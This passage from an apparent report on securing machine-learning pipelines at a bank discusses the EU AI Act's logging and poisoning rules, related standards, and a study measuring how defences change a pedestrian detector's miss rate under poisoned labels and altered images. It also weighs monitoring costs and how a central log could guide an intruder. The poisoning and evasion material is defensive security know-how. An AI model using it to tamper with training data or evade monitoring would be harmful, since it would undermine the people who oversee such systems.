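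The EU AI Act is binding, and its Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can trace how a system operated. Companies must generally keep these logs for at least six months, which is too short for a model that stays in use for two years. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to alter a system, including, where appropriate, measures to detect and respond to poisoned training data. Neither article specifically requires a record of who opened a notebook or downloaded a weights file, and the Act largely exempts research and development before a system goes on the market or into use.

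The Act's high-risk duties probably don't apply to the fraud model, because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts financial fraud detection. They could well apply to the model that the bank's lending analyst built in a notebook, if its scores affect who gets a loan. The bank may have more legal duties for a model that its security team might never have found than for the one it monitors most closely.

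| Text | Status in late 2026 | Binding on the bank? | Development or deployed system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST control overlays | Outline from January 2026; no public draft listed by October 20 | No | Both, but theft control only after training |
| Megas and colleagues' profile | Preliminary draft from December 2025, under review | No | Both |
| Joint agency guidelines | Published November 2023 | No | Both, with logging mainly after deployment |
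| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published December 2025 | No, unless a contract or rule requires it | Both, except research-only systems |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 15 | In force since August 2024; high-risk duties originally due August 2, 2026 | Yes, for high-risk systems in the EU | Mainly the deployed system; Article 15 also covers poisoned training data |

The bank should check the date in the last row against the current consolidated text, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk duties, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

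A company could comply with Article 12 and still get as poor a result for retraining as the bank did. The official texts help an auditor decide what to ask about, but the auditor still has to test the monitoring to find out whether it works.

### Evidence that such programmes work

*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed trial of a security programme for machine learning pipelines, a case study of a system that detects pedestrians in street images. The programme, which the researchers designed themselves, has eight roles, from business managers to a dedicated security engineer. It includes activity logs, approval of model updates by two people and incident response plans.

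The experiments tested only how well the model works when someone tampers with its data. The researchers used 2,975 training images and 500 test images from German cities. They moved some of the labels in the training data or made small changes to the test images, then compared an ordinary model with one that had four technical defences, such as training on deliberately altered images. They measured the miss rate, roughly the share of pedestrians the system fails to detect, averaged over several levels of false alarms.

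| Condition | Miss rate without defences | Miss rate with defences |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned training labels (10% probability) | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Altered test images, first method | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| Altered test images, two methods combined | 61.4% | 22.8% |

When labels were poisoned, the defences lowered the miss rate by 8.9 percentage points, but without an attack they raised it by 1.5 points. They would therefore reduce misses on average only if the training data were poisoned in more than about 14% of cases. A company might still want them if attacks were rarer than that, because one very bad failure can matter more than the average.

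The defended system also took 47 milliseconds per image instead of 39. Security monitoring used another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12% to 15% more processor time. That monitoring consisted of continuous statistical analysis and checks for drift, so these figures are a poor guide to the overhead of audit logs.

Zhang and colleagues' study provides good evidence for hardening a model but almost none about security monitoring. They didn't stage a break-in, so their results don't show whether the activity logs would have revealed an intruder or how long an analyst would have taken to respond. They tested one system and one data set, and they warn that their settings may not suit other uses. In some tests, the defences applied during training did about as well alone as the full set of four.

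*Towards Secure MLOps* is a literature review and doesn't measure a working programme. The surveys with stated samples, including Siva Kumar and colleagues' interviews and the recent surveys on unapproved AI tools, don't compare how quickly companies with and without pipeline monitoring discovered an intruder.

The evidence for commercial detection products comes from the vendors' own claims. Neither Microsoft's account of Defender nor Elastic's notes on its rules includes the share of attacks the product misses. Until someone publishes an independent comparison, a buyer should ask the vendor to run the product during the bank's own five-action test.

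### Objections to wider monitoring

The most important logs are cheap to collect, but staff time is expensive. Three testers who each spend four days on the test twice a year use 24 working days a year, and the bank also needs engineers to maintain the connections between logs and someone on call at night. This would be a waste of money for the forecast of cash machine demand, so the bank should monitor a few high-ranked assets properly and accept basic logging for the rest. Small companies have a harder choice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a small team may have to combine several of their eight roles, which weakens the separation of duties. A company with three models and no night shift might do better to restrict access tightly than to collect alerts that nobody will read.

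Data scientists who know that the bank records every notebook command may avoid risky ideas or move their experiments to personal accounts that the bank doesn't monitor. They can't easily verify a promise to use the logs only for security, so someone outside the security team should regularly review who searched the logs and why.

The test can also show which records the bank doesn't need. If analysts get the same score with only the account, model, action and time, the bank has little reason to give them the text of every command. It might keep the text only for the few notebooks that can change production models. Some records also protect researchers from false suspicion.

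Software that watches every process can slow a training job, and approvals make people wait. But the scheduler, the storage service and the firewall can record most of the necessary events without running anything inside the job. If the bank is considering a monitor on the machine, it can run the same job 20 times with the monitor and 20 times without it, then use the measured delay to decide.

Separating monitoring from hardening also helps. Zhang and colleagues needed 450 passes through the training data instead of 290 with their strongest setting, but the extra passes made the model more resistant to manipulation. Keeping a record of the training run wouldn't require extra passes.

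A SIEM that links people, roles, models and storage locations would be very useful to an intruder, because it would show where the fraud model's weights are, who can reach them and perhaps which logs the bank has turned off. The bank can reduce this danger by keeping sensitive content out of the central log and holding the log in a separate account. Some risk remains because analysts need to search the log, and an intruder could steal an analyst's credentials.

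Leaving the same records scattered across a dozen systems, often with weaker protection, would make them hard for the bank's analysts to use and still let an intruder find them. As a sixth action in its test, the bank can have a tester with an analyst's account try to export a year of entries from the log store, while the referee records whether anyone notices.
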